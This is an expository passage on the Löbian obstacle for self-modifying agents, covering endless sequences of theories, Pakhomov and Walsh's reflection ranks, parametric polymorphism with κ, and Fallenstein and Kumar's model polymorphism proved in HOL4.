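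Fallenstein and Soares extend the method to agents that add up rewards over an infinite future, with later rewards discounted. An action requires a proof that its total is at least as large as the fallback's. For any cut-off date, the action's total is at most its rewards up to that date plus the maximum that could still follow, and the fallback's total is at least its rewards up to that date. The required inequality therefore holds if and only if, for every pair of dates, the action's upper limit is at least the fallback's lower limit. If rewards and discounts are computable, each of these comparisons is a finite calculation, so the whole claim is Π₁.

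The successors in Fallenstein's sequence still get weaker, because Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent and Tₙ₊₁ cannot prove this about itself. Fallenstein argues that the loss is limited when strength is measured by proof-theoretic ordinal, a standard measure for mathematical theories. The ordinals cannot rise as n increases, and no sequence of ordinals can fall forever, so from some point on all the theories have the same ordinal. Fallenstein conjectured that they all have the ordinal of PA from the start, but had not checked. The guard need not refer to ZFC. It can refer to proofs of a contradiction in T₀ instead, and the theories are then consistent provided that statements of consistency can be added to PA repeatedly, any finite number of times, without contradiction.

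Logicians already knew the main result. Friedman, Smoryński and Solovay had independently answered a question from the logician Haim Gaifman by showing that a program can list an endless sequence of sound theories, each of which proves the next consistent. Fallenstein's note connects such a sequence to agents and shows which goals they can safely pursue with it.

### How much trust an endless sequence allows

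Pakhomov and Walsh (2018), in *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis*, determine how far this trust can extend. They sort statements by the number of alternations between "for every" and "there is" at the front. A Π₂ statement has the form "for every x there is a y such that ...", and a Π₃ statement has the form "for every x there is a y such that for every z ...", where the rest is a condition that a bounded calculation can check. A theory is Π₃-sound if all its Π₃ theorems are true, and likewise for the other classes.

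| Each theory proves that the next is | A goal of this form | Can a program list an endless sequence of theories that are sound in this sense? |
|---|---|---|
| Π₁-sound (equivalent to consistent) | The registers never change again | Yes |
| Π₂-sound | After every step, someone presses the button again | Yes |
| Π₃-sound | Each register in an infinite row eventually stops changing | No |

The negative result covers sequences of theories in which a program can list both the sequence and the axioms of each theory. Each theory must also extend elementary arithmetic (EA), which is much weaker than PA. If every Tₙ in such a sequence proves that Tₙ₊₁ is Π₃-sound, then T₀ is not Π₃-sound. Łełyk and Walsh add that with the usual definition of provability, the proof needs a base theory slightly stronger than EA, but PA contains that theory too.

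The proof applies Gödel's second incompleteness theorem to the claim, D, that such a sequence exists. We reason in EA with D as an extra axiom. D gives us a sequence, from which we remove the first theory, T₀. Each remaining theory still proves that the next one is Π₃-sound. This is a true Π₂ statement, since it has the form "for every theory there is a proof". A Π₃-sound theory is consistent with every true Π₂ statement, so T₀ remains consistent when we add this one. T₀ also proves that T₁ is Π₃-sound, so with the added statement it proves D, using the shortened sequence as its example. Since a consistent theory containing EA proves D, EA plus D is consistent. We showed this within EA plus D, so that theory proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem it is therefore inconsistent, so D is false.

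This rules out a sound version of the 2013 sequence. If a program can list the theories and each proves the full soundness schema for the next, then T₀ proves some false Π₃ statement, because the full schema includes the Π₃ instances. Changing the guard cannot avoid this. The result does not apply to Fallenstein's sequence, because its theories prove much less about one another.

The positive result for Π₂ statements looks surprising after the button example, because "some agent presses" is a simple Π₂ statement. In Pakhomov and Walsh's sequence, each agent's theory proves that a later agent will press, and one does, because the theory is right about statements of this kind. The two cases differ in how long an agent needs to find the proof that would let it wait. With the 2013 guard, an agent has to check only one number, so a modest time limit is enough and every agent waits. In Pakhomov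 and Walsh's sequence, the necessary checks grow so quickly that, under any computable schedule of time limits, some agents run out of time and press.

The restriction to sequences that a program can list also matters. A line of programs in which each builds the next without outside input meets it automatically, but agents that choose their successors' theories in response to unpredictable events might not. The logicians Antonio Montalbán and Volodymyr Shavrukov independently asked whether the negative result still holds for sequences that a program could compute if it had the answers to the halting problem, the question of which programs eventually stop. Łełyk and Walsh found that the answer depends on how the sequence specifies its theories. If it gives each theory as a program that lists the axioms, as a builder would when writing its successor's code, the negative result holds, provided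 that each theory proves that the sequence has a next entry. If it instead gives a formula that picks out the axioms directly, the negative result fails.

Even these exceptions disappear when the trust is stronger. Pakhomov and Walsh consider theories that extend ACA₀, which deals with numbers and sets of numbers and proves the same statements of arithmetic as PA. A Π¹₁ statement begins "for every set of numbers" and then makes an arithmetical claim about that set. They prove that no infinite sequence of Π¹₁-sound extensions of ACA₀, computable or not, has each theory proving the next Π¹₁-sound. Every such theory therefore has an ordinal rank. An agent that must prove its successor Π¹₁-sound can approve only successors of lower rank, so its chain of successors must end, as it did on the ladder.

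## How does parametric polymorphism restore trust between equals?

In the endless sequences of theories, every successor still reasons in a weaker theory than its builder. Parametric polymorphism, the second repair in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 paper, lets both agents use the same theory. It adds a symbol κ (kappa) to the language of arithmetic for an unspecified whole number. An agent may then rely on its successor's proofs if κ is greater than 0, but it must replace κ with κ − 1 in whatever the successor proves.

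### One design for every level of the ladder

The idea came from Benja Fallenstein, who tried it on a game in a 2012 forum post, *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1*. An opponent shows the player a program. The player can take the winnings so far, accept the program, or self-destruct and lose everything. Accepting doubles the winnings and lets the program make the next choice, when the opponent will show it another program. The player should therefore accept only programs that never self-destruct, that accept only programs that never self-destruct, and so on. A player that reasons in a theory from the ladder, such as PA+7, can't accept itself.

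Fallenstein's remedy was a single theory that can be read as any level of the ladder, depending on the value of κ. The name "parametric polymorphism" comes from programming, where a polymorphic function works on inputs of many types. For example, the function that returns its input unchanged works on numbers, text and even itself. Fallenstein noted that logicians usually avoid paradoxes of self-reference by replacing one object with a hierarchy of objects, and suggested that an object that belongs to several levels at once can sometimes work better.

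The first proof had a flaw. Fallenstein published a new version in *How to cheat Löb's theorem my second try*, and the 2013 paper uses essentially the same construction.

### The axioms

The theory, Tκ, contains PA, with κ allowed in its formulas. For each formula φ(x) it also has the axiom

κ > 0 → for every x, if φ(x) is provable in Tκ, then φ(x)[κ−1].

The notation φ(x)[κ−1] means φ(x) with κ replaced by κ − 1. If φ doesn't mention κ, nothing changes, so one axiom is "if κ > 0 and Tκ proves 2 + 6 = 9, then 2 + 6 = 9". If φ is "κ < 10", the axiom is "if κ > 0 and Tκ proves κ < 10, then κ − 1 < 10".

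In this section, □φ means that φ is provable in Tκ. Giving κ a value affects only the occurrences of κ outside boxes. For example, □(κ < 10) is a statement about the code number of the text "κ < 10", and that number is the same whatever κ stands for.

### Why the theory doesn't collapse

Herreshoff raised an obvious objection to Fallenstein's first attempt. The false statement 0 = 1 contains no κ, so lowering κ leaves it alone. Doesn't the theory then prove "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1", which by Löb's theorem would make it inconsistent? It doesn't, because the axiom begins with "κ > 0". Tκ proves only

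κ > 0 → (□(0 = 1) → 0 = 1),

and Löb's theorem applies only to the part in brackets. If Tκ could prove κ > 0, it would prove that part too, and it would be inconsistent.

Another reader suggested replacing κ with 15. This produces a different theory that proves the full soundness schema for Tκ, because 15 is greater than 0 and the boxes in the axioms still refer to Tκ. Löb's theorem allows this, much as it allows PA+1 to prove the soundness schema for PA.

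The condition κ > 0 might seem to be enough by itself, which would make the lowering of κ unnecessary. Suppose we leave κ unchanged, so that each axiom becomes κ > 0 → (□φ → φ). Let φ be the statement κ = 0. The altered theory can now argue as follows:

1. Suppose it is provable that κ = 0.
2. If κ > 0, the axiom applies and gives κ = 0, which is a contradiction.
3. So κ = 0.

This proves □(κ = 0) → κ = 0, and by Löb's theorem the altered theory proves κ = 0. The theory remains consistent, but its extra axioms apply only when κ > 0, so an agent can't use them. With the lowering in place, step 2 gives only κ − 1 = 0, and the argument proves only that if κ = 0 is provable, then κ is at most 1. This conclusion is weaker than κ = 0, so Löb's theorem doesn't apply.

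### Why the axioms are true

These arguments remove two routes to a contradiction. Fallenstein ruled out all others by proving that every axiom of Tκ is true of the ordinary whole numbers, whichever whole number κ stands for. The proof is by induction on the value of κ.

Suppose first that κ is 0. Every extra axiom begins "if κ > 0", which is false, so the axioms hold trivially. The axioms of PA are true as well.

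Now suppose that all the axioms are true when κ is n. Logical inference preserves truth, so all the theorems of Tκ are also true when κ is n. We have to show that the extra axioms remain true when κ is n + 1. Take any formula φ(x) and any number m, and suppose that Tκ proves φ(m). Then φ(m) is true when κ is n. The axiom's conclusion is φ(m) with κ − 1 in place of κ. When κ is n + 1, κ − 1 is n, so the conclusion is true, and therefore so is the axiom.

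For example, suppose Tκ proved κ < 10. That theorem would have to be true when κ is 9, and the axiom would conclude that κ − 1 < 10 when κ is 10, which is correct. Tκ can't actually prove κ < 10, because it is false when κ is 10, and it can't prove κ > 0, because that is false when κ is 0. The theory sets no upper limit on κ and no lower limit above 0.

The proof works for starting theories other than PA, as long as their axioms are true of the ordinary whole numbers. It also avoids the defect of the 2013 sequence, whose theories prove that ZFC is inconsistent.

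### Two generations at the registers

To use Tκ, an agent needs a goal that mentions κ. In the register world, let a failure be any step at which the registers hold something other than their original contents or a correct pair. Safe(b, n) now means "if the agent takes action b, no failure occurs in the next n steps", starting with the step in which the agent acts. The agent takes b only after it finds a proof in Tκ of

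Safe(b, κ).

A1 is considering whether to build A0, which follows the same rule and reasons in the same theory but has more memory for its search. Building takes one step and doesn't touch the registers, and A0 acts in the step after that. A1 can argue:

1. For every action b, if A0 takes b, then □Safe(b, κ). A1 proves this by reading A0's code.
2. Suppose κ > 0. By the axiom for Safe, □Safe(b, κ) implies Safe(b, κ − 1).
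3. So any action A0 takes is safe for κ − 1 steps. If A0 takes no action, the registers keep their contents, which is also safe.
4. The step in which A1 builds A0 is safe too. Together with the κ − 1 steps that follow, this makes κ steps.
5. Suppose instead that κ = 0. Then there are no steps in which a failure could occur.
6. Either way, building A0 is safe for κ steps.

The last line contains no condition on κ, so it has the form that A1's rule requires, and A1 builds A0. With its larger memory, A0 finds the pair 2 and 6. It proves by arithmetic that the pair is correct and will remain in the registers for any number of steps, including κ, so it writes the pair. It can't prove that 3 and 5 are safe, because writing them causes a failure in the first step, which would make the theorem false when κ is 1.

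κ drops only at line 2, where A1 uses A0's theorem. A0's own proof still covers κ steps, but A1 can rely on it for one step fewer. The step that A1 spends on building makes up the difference:

| If κ is | A1's proof about building A0 covers | A1 relies on A0's proof for |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No steps | No steps |
| 1 | Step 1 | No steps |
| 2 | Steps 1 and 2 | Step 2 |
| 3 | Steps 1 to 3 | Steps 2 and 3 |

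If A0 decides to build a further successor, it can use the same argument, and A1 doesn't have to consider that case separately. The design therefore tiles. Every theorem of Tκ is true for every value of κ, so when A1 proves that an action is safe for κ steps, the action is safe for any number of steps. A person who has followed the soundness proof can conclude that no failure ever occurs, although A1 can't.

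Fallenstein's game player accepts itself by the same reasoning. It searches a fixed but enormous number of theorems and doubles the stakes if one of them shows that the next program is safe for κ steps. The proof that the player itself is safe is short because it relies only on the player's rule and doesn't require simulating the search.

### A rival that needs no κ

Parametric polymorphism's success in the game is weaker evidence for the approach because quining also solves the game. In quining, a program contains a description of its own code. It can then accept any program that it proves will behave as it does, without needing the soundness schema. Wei Dai, a participant in the discussions, found a version that also accepted variants of itself that used stronger theories. He asked Fallenstein in a private message for a problem that parametric polymorphism could solve but quining could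 not. Fallenstein replied under *How to cheat Löb's theorem my second try* that this was a good point and that no example had come to mind yet.

In the comments on *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1*, Yudkowsky objected that the versions of quining he and Herreshoff had examined treat self-modification as a special case. Such an agent can approve a rewrite of its own code, but it has no comparable way to approve a copy of itself that it builds out of transistors. He wanted the agent to judge both by their predicted consequences, as it judges any other action. A1's argument does this using A0's rule of action and the machine's behaviour, and it would be the same whether A0 replaced A1 or ran on a separate computer.

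Yudkowsky also objected that a parent that knows its successor's exact strategy in advance violates the Vingean principle. A commenter answered with a variant of the game in which later programs get more computing time and the opponent encrypts the programs it shows them. The first program can't work out what most of its successors will do, yet the quining solution still succeeds. The main remaining objection to quining is therefore that it treats self-modification as a special case.

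### What the horizon costs

A1's guarantee covers κ steps, and A1 can't extend it to all future steps because the inference from "true of κ" to "true of every number" is invalid in Tκ. For example, Tκ proves "if κ > 0, then Tκ is consistent". If the inference were valid, substituting 1 for κ would give a proof in Tκ of its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

An unspecified horizon is a serious handicap for an agent that has to weigh gains and losses over time, though it does little harm when the goal is to avoid failures. Suppose an investment costs 1 unit now and pays 5 units at step 10. Over κ steps, it comes out ahead if κ is at least 10 and behind if κ is between 1 and 9. Tκ doesn't fix the value of κ, so the agent can't prove that investing is at least as good as doing nothing, or the reverse. It would have the same problem with almost any plan whose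 gains come later than its losses.

Nor can the agent simply keep a goal that doesn't mention κ. Let Safe(b) again be the original claim that b leads to the goal or to the default outcome. For a successor that acts on proofs of Safe(b), the axiom gives A1 only

κ > 0 → Safe(b).

A1 can't prove κ > 0, so it can't remove the condition, and its rule doesn't let it build the successor. This is the Löbian obstacle again, and it explains why the agent's goal has to change along with its theory.

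### Where mathematical strength is lost

Tκ is exactly as strong as PA on statements that don't mention κ. Replacing every κ outside a box with 0 turns any Tκ proof of such a statement into a PA proof, because the extra axioms then begin "if 0 > 0" and PA can prove them all. Since PA can't prove Goodstein's theorem, neither can an agent that reasons in Tκ. The agent can prove "if κ > 0, then every Goodstein sequence reaches 0", but it can't remove the condition.

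In *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1*, Fallenstein described a similar limit on the first version of the theory, called that version "rather weak", and suggested strengthening it with the infinitely many axioms κ > 1, κ > 2, κ > 3, … Any single proof uses only finitely many of these axioms, and a large enough value of κ makes those true, so no contradiction follows. Adding them all to Tκ gives a theory that proves Goodstein's theorem, but its boxes still refer to the original Tκ. An agent using the enlarged theory could therefore approve successors that reason in Tκ, but not its equals, which reason in the enlarged theory. If the boxes referred to the enlarged theory instead, that theory would prove its own consistency and so be inconsistent by Löb's theorem.

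One could instead keep the theory and relax the rule of action. Suppose A1 may take b if Tκ proves "if κ > 10, then Safe(b)". This agent can use Goodstein's theorem. But when it considers a successor with the same rule, the axiom lowers κ by 1 in the successor's proof, so the condition "κ > 10" becomes "κ − 1 > 10", or "κ > 11". A1 may assume only that κ > 10, so it can't approve the successor. It can approve one that assumes κ > 9, which can approve one that assumes κ > 8. After eleven rewrites, the agents have no assumption about κ left, and the chain stops.

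Each stage does lose strength, because Tκ with the assumption κ > 10 proves that Tκ with the assumption κ > 9 is consistent. This is the same ladder as before, except that the numbers are now in the rule of action instead of the theory. Fallenstein's *Decreasing mathematical strength in one formalization of parametric polymorphism*, listed in MIRI's *7 new technical reports and a new paper* (2013), is about a loss of strength in one version of the method.

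The agents that built A0 in the register world avoid this loss. Their theory and their rule stay the same from one generation to the next, and one can build a stronger agent by starting from a theory stronger than PA. However, these agents can't state a goal without κ.

### The button again

The goal in the procrastination paradox is that someone presses the button at some time. This goal isn't limited to the next κ steps, so we have to restate it. The natural choice is "someone presses the button within κ steps", with pressing now as the fallback that needs no proof.

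An agent in Tκ never waits under this goal. If κ is 1, only an immediate press achieves the goal. A proof that waiting achieves it would have to be correct for every value of κ, including 1, so no such proof exists. The agent therefore falls back on pressing the button, which removes the paradox.

The same reasoning limits what the agent can prove about achieving its goals. If a task takes ten steps, the statement that the agent will finish it within κ steps is false when κ is 9, so the agent can't prove it, however competent it is. Restating the goal as "no failure occurs within κ steps" makes proofs possible again, but an agent that never presses the button also meets that goal. The method therefore suits an agent that has to keep something from going wrong, but not one that has to get something done in more than one step.

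### Kosoy's use of the method

In 2014 Vanessa Kosoy applied parametric polymorphism to a mathematical measure of general intelligence. The measure depends on counting proofs in a fixed formal system, so the Löbian obstacle can distort its scores. If an agent makes decisions by searching for proofs in that system, the system cannot prove in general that the agent is trustworthy, so the agent might get a low score even though it acts well.

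Kosoy changed κ so that it no longer sets a time limit. The agent instead has an oracle, an idealised device that answers yes to every question of the form "is κ greater than n?" The agent may take an action if Tκ proves, for some number n, that the action achieves the goal provided κ > n. It asks the oracle before it relies on that condition.

The successor's rule cancels the drop in κ by interpreting both the oracle's answers and the successor's goal in terms of κ + 1. When the builder applies the axiom to one of the successor's proofs, κ + 1 becomes κ, so the builder gets a conclusion about its own goal. The builder still has to assume that κ > 0, but its rule now allows that assumption. The goal therefore doesn't have to be about the next κ steps. Kosoy wanted this freedom because an agent can't prove useful bounds on its expected utility if that utility depends only on a period of unknown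 length.

The procrastination paradox then comes back, as Kosoy agreed when a MIRI researcher asked about the button. If κ were an ordinary whole number, the oracle would have to answer no to large enough questions, and an agent that got this answer would fall back on pressing the button. The agents' proofs are correct for every whole-number κ. But the real oracle never answers no, so it doesn't match any whole number, and the agents can go on waiting forever.

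Kosoy's response was to restrict the goals. The agents are safe if every violation of the goal becomes irreparable after finitely many steps. In one of Kosoy's examples, the agents must add 1 to each square number in turn, outputting 1, 2, 5, 10 and so on, but they also meet the goal if their first departure from this sequence is a 0. Any other first departure irreparably violates the goal at that step. The button goal doesn't qualify because someone could still press the button after any finite wait.

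This restriction is much the same as limiting goals to κ steps in the original method, or to Π₁ statements in Fallenstein's sequence of sound theories. Kosoy didn't consider it severe. Kosoy also tried using ordinals instead of whole numbers, so that an agent could prove that its line of successors would never end, but that version contained an error.

### What the inventors claimed for it

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff offered parametric polymorphism, like the endless sequence of theories, to show that avoiding the obstacle is technically possible. They considered neither method plausible as the basic structure of a rational agent. According to the abstract of *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, their techniques leave the underlying puzzles of rational coherence "only partially addressed". It's hard to say what κ would represent to an agent that believed Tκ. The agent would hold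 that its successors' proofs are reliable up to some number, with no account of what the number measures or why their reliability should depend on it.

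## How does model polymorphism work, and what was checked by machine?

Model polymorphism replaces the unexplained number κ with a count of nested universes of sets. An agent relies on its successor's proofs because they hold in a smaller universe than its own. Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) gave a computer-checked proof of the method's central step in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL with an application to model polymorphism*.

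### A theory and its models

A model of a theory is a mathematical structure in which all the theory's axioms are true. The ordinary whole numbers are a model of PA. PA also has nonstandard models, which contain the ordinary whole numbers and extra elements larger than all of them. Rules of inference preserve truth, so whatever a theory proves is true in all its models.

A statement can be true in a model of arithmetic but false of the ordinary numbers. For example, PA plus the axiom "PA is inconsistent" has models, but they are all nonstandard, and the "proof" of a contradiction is coded by an element that is not an ordinary number. In *The Procrastination Paradox*, Yudkowsky (2013) reports a theorem by Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong implying that the theories in the endless sequence of 2013 also have only nonstandard models.

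Suppose A1 knows that A0 has proved an action safe. Then "this action is safe" is true in every model of A0's theory. A1 can use this fact if its own theory proves that A0's theory has a model and that "safe" means the same in that model as it does outside. A1 can then get from "provable" to "true", the step that Löb's theorem blocked, by way of "true in the model".

A1 cannot prove that its own theory has a model, because any theory with a model is consistent and, by Gödel's second theorem, A1 cannot prove its own theory consistent. It therefore has to assume something that A0's proofs don't use.

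### Universes inside universes

The extra assumption comes from set theory. A cardinal is a size that a set can have, and a large-cardinal assumption states that some set has a size ZFC cannot prove to exist. Fallenstein and Kumar use strongly inaccessible cardinals. A set µ has such a size if

- µ is larger than the set of whole numbers;
- any set smaller than µ has fewer subsets than µ has members;
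- combining fewer than µ sets, each smaller than µ, always gives a set smaller than µ.

The set of whole numbers meets the last two conditions. A finite set has only finitely many subsets, and combining finitely many finite sets gives a finite set, so neither operation produces an infinite set from finite ones. Likewise, neither produces an inaccessible set from smaller ones.

An inaccessible µ supplies a universe of sets. It has as many members as it has subsets smaller than itself, so one can pair each member x with one of those subsets and treat x as the set whose elements are the members of that subset. The second condition then ensures that the universe also contains the set of all subsets of any set in it. The third does the same for unions, and the first provides an infinite set.

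If µ contains a smaller inaccessible set, the universe built from µ has another universe inside it. Fallenstein and Kumar write LCA(t) for the statement that µ is the outermost of t nested inaccessible sets. LCA(0) requires only that µ be at least as large as a certain basic infinite set. LCA(t + 1) requires that µ be inaccessible and contain a smaller set for which LCA(t) holds. So whenever LCA(t + 1) is true, there is a model in which LCA(t) is true.

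### One parent and one successor

Fallenstein and Kumar illustrate the method with an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can replace itself with an updated version. If every update had to keep the replacement mechanism and its proof checker unchanged, the designers could verify those parts once. Verification is harder if an update can change the mechanism, because the new one will approve further updates by its own rules.

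Let Safe(t, v) mean "version v, and any updated versions it permits, behave safely for t updates". The parent installs a successor v only if it receives a proof of

for every t, LCA(t) → Safe(t, v).

The proof may use only the ordinary axioms. LCA(t) appears in it as a condition. One can now show that the parent meets the requirement it sets for its successor:

1. When t is 0, no update takes place, so it is enough to check that the parent's own code behaves safely. This gives Safe(0, parent).
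2. For larger numbers, suppose that LCA(t + 1) holds. Then there is a model M in which LCA(t) is true.
3. The parent installs v only with a proof that LCA(t) implies Safe(t, v). What is provable is true in M, so Safe(t, v) is true in M.
4. Safe means the same in M as it does outside, so Safe(t, v) is true.
5. Installing v uses one update and v is safe for t more, so Safe(t + 1, parent) holds.
6. Therefore, for every t, LCA(t) → Safe(t, parent).

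This design tiles because line 6 has the same form as the proof the parent requires. Trusting the successor uses up one inaccessible set at line 2, and counting the installation as an update makes up for it at line 5. The argument may use a different model M for each value of t, which Fallenstein and Kumar say is roughly where the name "model polymorphism" comes from.

For model polymorphism, Fallenstein and Kumar cite *Vingean Reflection*, a technical report by Fallenstein and Soares that MIRI released in January 2015. The forum post *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, written after a MIRI workshop, uses "model polymorphism" as a new name for the method with κ. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews* (2016), Soares says the method had already passed peer review in Fallenstein and Soares's 2014 paper on self-reference, but that paper sets out only the finite ladder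 and the endless sequence of sound theories.

### A logic inside itself

Higher-order logic (HOL) gives every expression a type, such as "number", "truth value" or "function from numbers to truth values". In HOL, "for every" can range over properties and functions as well as objects, so induction can be stated in one sentence, where PA needs a separate axiom for each formula. HOL4 is a theorem prover for this logic, a program that accepts a theorem only if it follows by HOL's rules.

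Reasoning about HOL in HOL4 requires distinguishing two copies of the logic. Outer HOL is the logic in which people work, and inner HOL is a description of the same logic, with its formulas and proofs as objects of study. John Harrison had written an early version of such a description for HOL Light, a related prover. Since HOL cannot prove itself consistent, *Towards self-verification of HOL Light* gives two related results. HOL with a new axiom about sets proves HOL consistent, and ordinary HOL proves the consistency of HOL without its axiom of infinity. Harrison thought this worthwhile because almost all the bugs in HOL provers had involved renaming variables, and those bugs lead to contradictions with or without the axiom of infinity.

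Kumar and others extended Harrison's description and used HOL4 to check that everything provable in inner HOL is true in all models of inner HOL. But a model can give a defined symbol an unintended meaning, so a formula's truth in some model doesn't by itself show that the formula is true in outer HOL.

Fallenstein and Kumar's program builds a model in which the symbols keep their meanings, using a function that copies outer objects into µ and gives different objects different copies. Given a sentence φ, the program works from the smallest parts of φ to the whole. At each stage, it proves that the inner expression stands for the copy of what the outer expression stands for. For example, if inner "x" stands for the copy of x, and the inner symbol for adding one stands for the copy of that operation, then inner "x + 1" stands for the copy of x + 1. Finally, the program proves that inner φ is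 true in the model exactly when φ holds outside.

The program also has to handle whatever the user has defined, so it replays each definition in inner HOL and adjusts the model to fit. HOL's polymorphism made this harder than expected. A single symbol in HOL can apply to lists of numbers, lists of truth values and so on, and the model has to interpret each version correctly. The program labels each version with its type and handles only the finitely many versions that φ uses. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) calls polymorphism the most important of several difficulties that the earlier theoretical work had not made obvious.

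The program cannot copy µ itself, because µ doesn't fit inside µ, so φ must not mention it. For any other φ, HOL4 proves the following, assuming that µ is inaccessible and larger than HOL's basic infinite type:

if φ is provable in inner HOL, then φ.

This works for false sentences as well as true ones. One of Fallenstein and Kumar's examples concerns the sentence "v is not one more than any whole number", which is true when v is 0 and false when v is 1. HOL4 proves in a single theorem that, for every v, if the sentence about v is provable then it is true. As with PA+1 and PA, Löb's theorem allows this because the outer theorem assumes more than the inner proofs do, in this case an inaccessible set.

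### Repeating the step

That difference prevents an agent from using the principle twice. If inner proofs may also assume an inaccessible set, the outer argument needs two, one larger than the other. More generally, if inner proofs assume n of them, the outer argument needs n + 1. The result is again a ladder of increasingly strong theories, here distinguished by their large cardinal assumptions.

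Model polymorphism gets round the problem by having the successor prove its claim for all values of t at once. The theorem that HOL4 checked is:

for every v, if "for every t, LCA(t) → Safe(t, v)" is provable in inner HOL, then for every t, LCA(t + 1) → Safe(t, v).

This theorem covers lines 2 to 4 of the operating system argument. The successor can use the same theorem in its own proof, so the principle can now be applied repeatedly. The theorem isn't specific to operating systems, and "safe" can be any property of t and v that HOL can define without type variables such as µ.

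To conclude that the first version is safe for any number of updates, a person still has to accept LCA(t) for every t, which ZFC cannot prove. Fallenstein and Kumar point out that it would follow from the existence of a Mahlo cardinal, an inaccessible cardinal so large that the number of inaccessible cardinals below it equals its own size. Set theorists commonly study this assumption, but it is much stronger than LCA(t) for every t.

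### No self-replacing program

HOL4 checked the logic of the argument but did not check any system that replaces itself. Fallenstein and Kumar use the operating system only as an illustration. They wrote no code for it and did not carry out line 1, the check of the parent's own behaviour, for any program. They did implement the automation for proving reflection principles, which includes about 1,800 lines of code for building the models and about 1,000 lines of supporting proofs.

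A working system would also need a proof checker that can run. Inner HOL defines which proofs are correct, but an outside reviewer noted that the project seemed to have no executable checker within HOL, and Soares agreed with the review. MIRI had announced that its next goal, funded by a grant from the Future of Life Institute, was to build toy agents that reason by model polymorphism. By September 2016 this work was "slow going", according to Soares, because HOL itself needed further development. He added that the aim was to encourage specialists in program verification to make tools that could handle systems that change, and that nobody intended to build practical AI out of theorem provers.

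The theorem prover Milawa was already able to replace its own proof checker when given a proof that everything the new checker accepts was provable under the old one. Myreen and Davis published a proof in 2014 that Milawa is sound. Its replacement rule avoids the Löbian obstacle because it never requires trust in a theorem that was unprovable under the old checker. The new checker can be faster or more convenient, but it cannot prove anything new. Fallenstein and Kumar suggested a version of HOL that would accept any new checker whose theorems are all true, even if some were unprovable under the old one, but left it for future work.

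### Compared with κ

Both kinds of polymorphism let an agent approve a successor with the same theory and the same rule, at the price of a number that drops by one:

| | Parametric polymorphism | Model polymorphism |
|---|---|---|
| What drops by one | κ, an unspecified whole number | t, the number of nested inaccessible sets |
| What the agent's theory needs | An extra axiom for each formula, about proofs in that theory | No extra axioms, since LCA(t) is a condition in each theorem |
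| What an outsider must accept to conclude that no failure ever occurs | The axioms of PA are true of the whole numbers | LCA(t) holds for every t |

Model polymorphism requires a stronger assumption, as the last row shows. Part of that extra strength is for convenience, because an inaccessible set is more than one needs for a model of HOL. Fallenstein and Kumar chose it because logicians know it well, and left the search for an exact equivalent to later work.

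The agent gets little mathematical benefit from these large assumptions. Its proofs must work for every t, including 0, where there are no inaccessible sets to use. For a statement that doesn't mention t or µ, the agent can therefore rely only on ordinary HOL. HOL is much stronger than PA and proves Goodstein's theorem, but one could also build parametric polymorphism on a theory stronger than PA.

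Model polymorphism gives the agent a reason for the drop, which the method with κ simply takes as an axiom. With models, the agent can prove that its successor's conclusions hold, because they are true in a universe with one level fewer. The assumption behind this is about sets and would make sense to someone who had never thought about agents.

*Vingean Reflection: Open Problems* proposes tests that show the remaining drawbacks of the falling number. In one, an agent examines its own code and decides whether to keep running. Many proof-based agents would shut down because they can't prove that they will be safe. Agents that use the endless sequences of theories avoid this by rewriting themselves whenever they examine their code. A polymorphic agent can keep running without a rewrite, so it passes. Yudkowsky objected that it meets the wording of the test but not its intent, because the agent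 trusts its future self only after the passage of time has made the one change the agent requires.

The same design fails when the copy is in the present. Suppose an agent faces a hard decision and sees an exact copy, in the same situation, work out an action on its own. Taking the same action would save the agent effort. But the copy's proof shows that the action is safe for t updates if LCA(t) holds, and the agent can use that proof only if LCA(t + 1) holds. No update has taken place to make up the difference, so the agent has to repeat the work. A similar problem arises when an agent finds a theorem that it wrote in a notebook a week earlier.

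One commenter thought the agent was right not to imitate. If agents could adopt an action just because a copy had taken it, they could all rely on one another without any of them having checked it. The post was changed in reply to require that the copy either decided without imitating anyone or belongs to a chain of imitators that starts with an agent that did the checking itself. With that condition, the refusal to imitate seems a real drawback, though a modest one if the agent has the resources to repeat the proof.

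### Later uses

Later work has made clearer use of the description of HOL beneath the reflection theorem than of the theorem itself. In *A Mechanised Semantics for HOL with Ad-hoc Overloading*, Åman Pohjola and Gengelbach started from that description to study a version of HOL in which one symbol can have different definitions for different types. They kept most of its syntax and some of its general machinery, but their consistency proof relies on a different construction of models. They used neither model polymorphism nor the program that matches inner and outer meanings.

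Amin's *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (2026) comes closer to the original purpose, with a running system that modifies itself only after a proof. It draws on a technique from Kumar's doctoral thesis, but not on the 2015 paper. The system is a tower of interpreters, programs that run other programs, and a program at one level can request a change to the rules of the level above. The program must supply a proof, checked by the theorem prover Lean, that the change extends the existing rules without changing the results they already give. The system accepted a change that made (2 3 4), previously meaningless, evaluate to 24 by multiplication. It rejected one that would have doubled every numerical result.

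Programs can also change the conditions for accepting a change, but only with approval from one level further up. Lean's proof-checking core, which everyone trusts, stays outside the tower, so no level has to prove that Lean's theorems are true. Amin lists the theory of repeated reflection among the open questions.

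## Can the obstacle be avoided by changing the logic or the meaning of trust?

The repairs described so far let an agent prove that its successor's conclusions are true, but they require either a weaker theory or a number that falls by one with each successor. Four other proposals change the agent's logic or require it to prove something weaker.

### From provable to assertible

In an interview, *Nik Weaver on Paradoxes of Rational Agency* (Muehlhauser 2014), the mathematician Nik Weaver illustrated the obstacle with a builder who must be sure that a spaceship won't blow up. A program the builder has verified reports that it has found a proof of A, the statement that the ship won't blow up. The builder now knows □A (that A is provable), but in a fixed theory can't infer A from this. The builder has to check the proof line by line, even though the result is certain in advance.

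A rule that □A permits whatever A permits doesn't conflict with Löb's theorem, because the builder never infers A from □A, but it fails when the builder can't tell which of the two holds. Suppose the builder can prove that the ship is safe if the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved conjecture about prime numbers, is true, and that a proof of the ship's safety exists if it is false. The builder then knows that either A or □A holds, but not which, so the rule permits nothing. Ignoring the boxes altogether would be unsafe, because it can turn a theorem into a false statement. For example, PA proves that if its own consistency is provable, so is 0 = 1. Without the boxes, this becomes "if PA is consistent, then 0 = 1".

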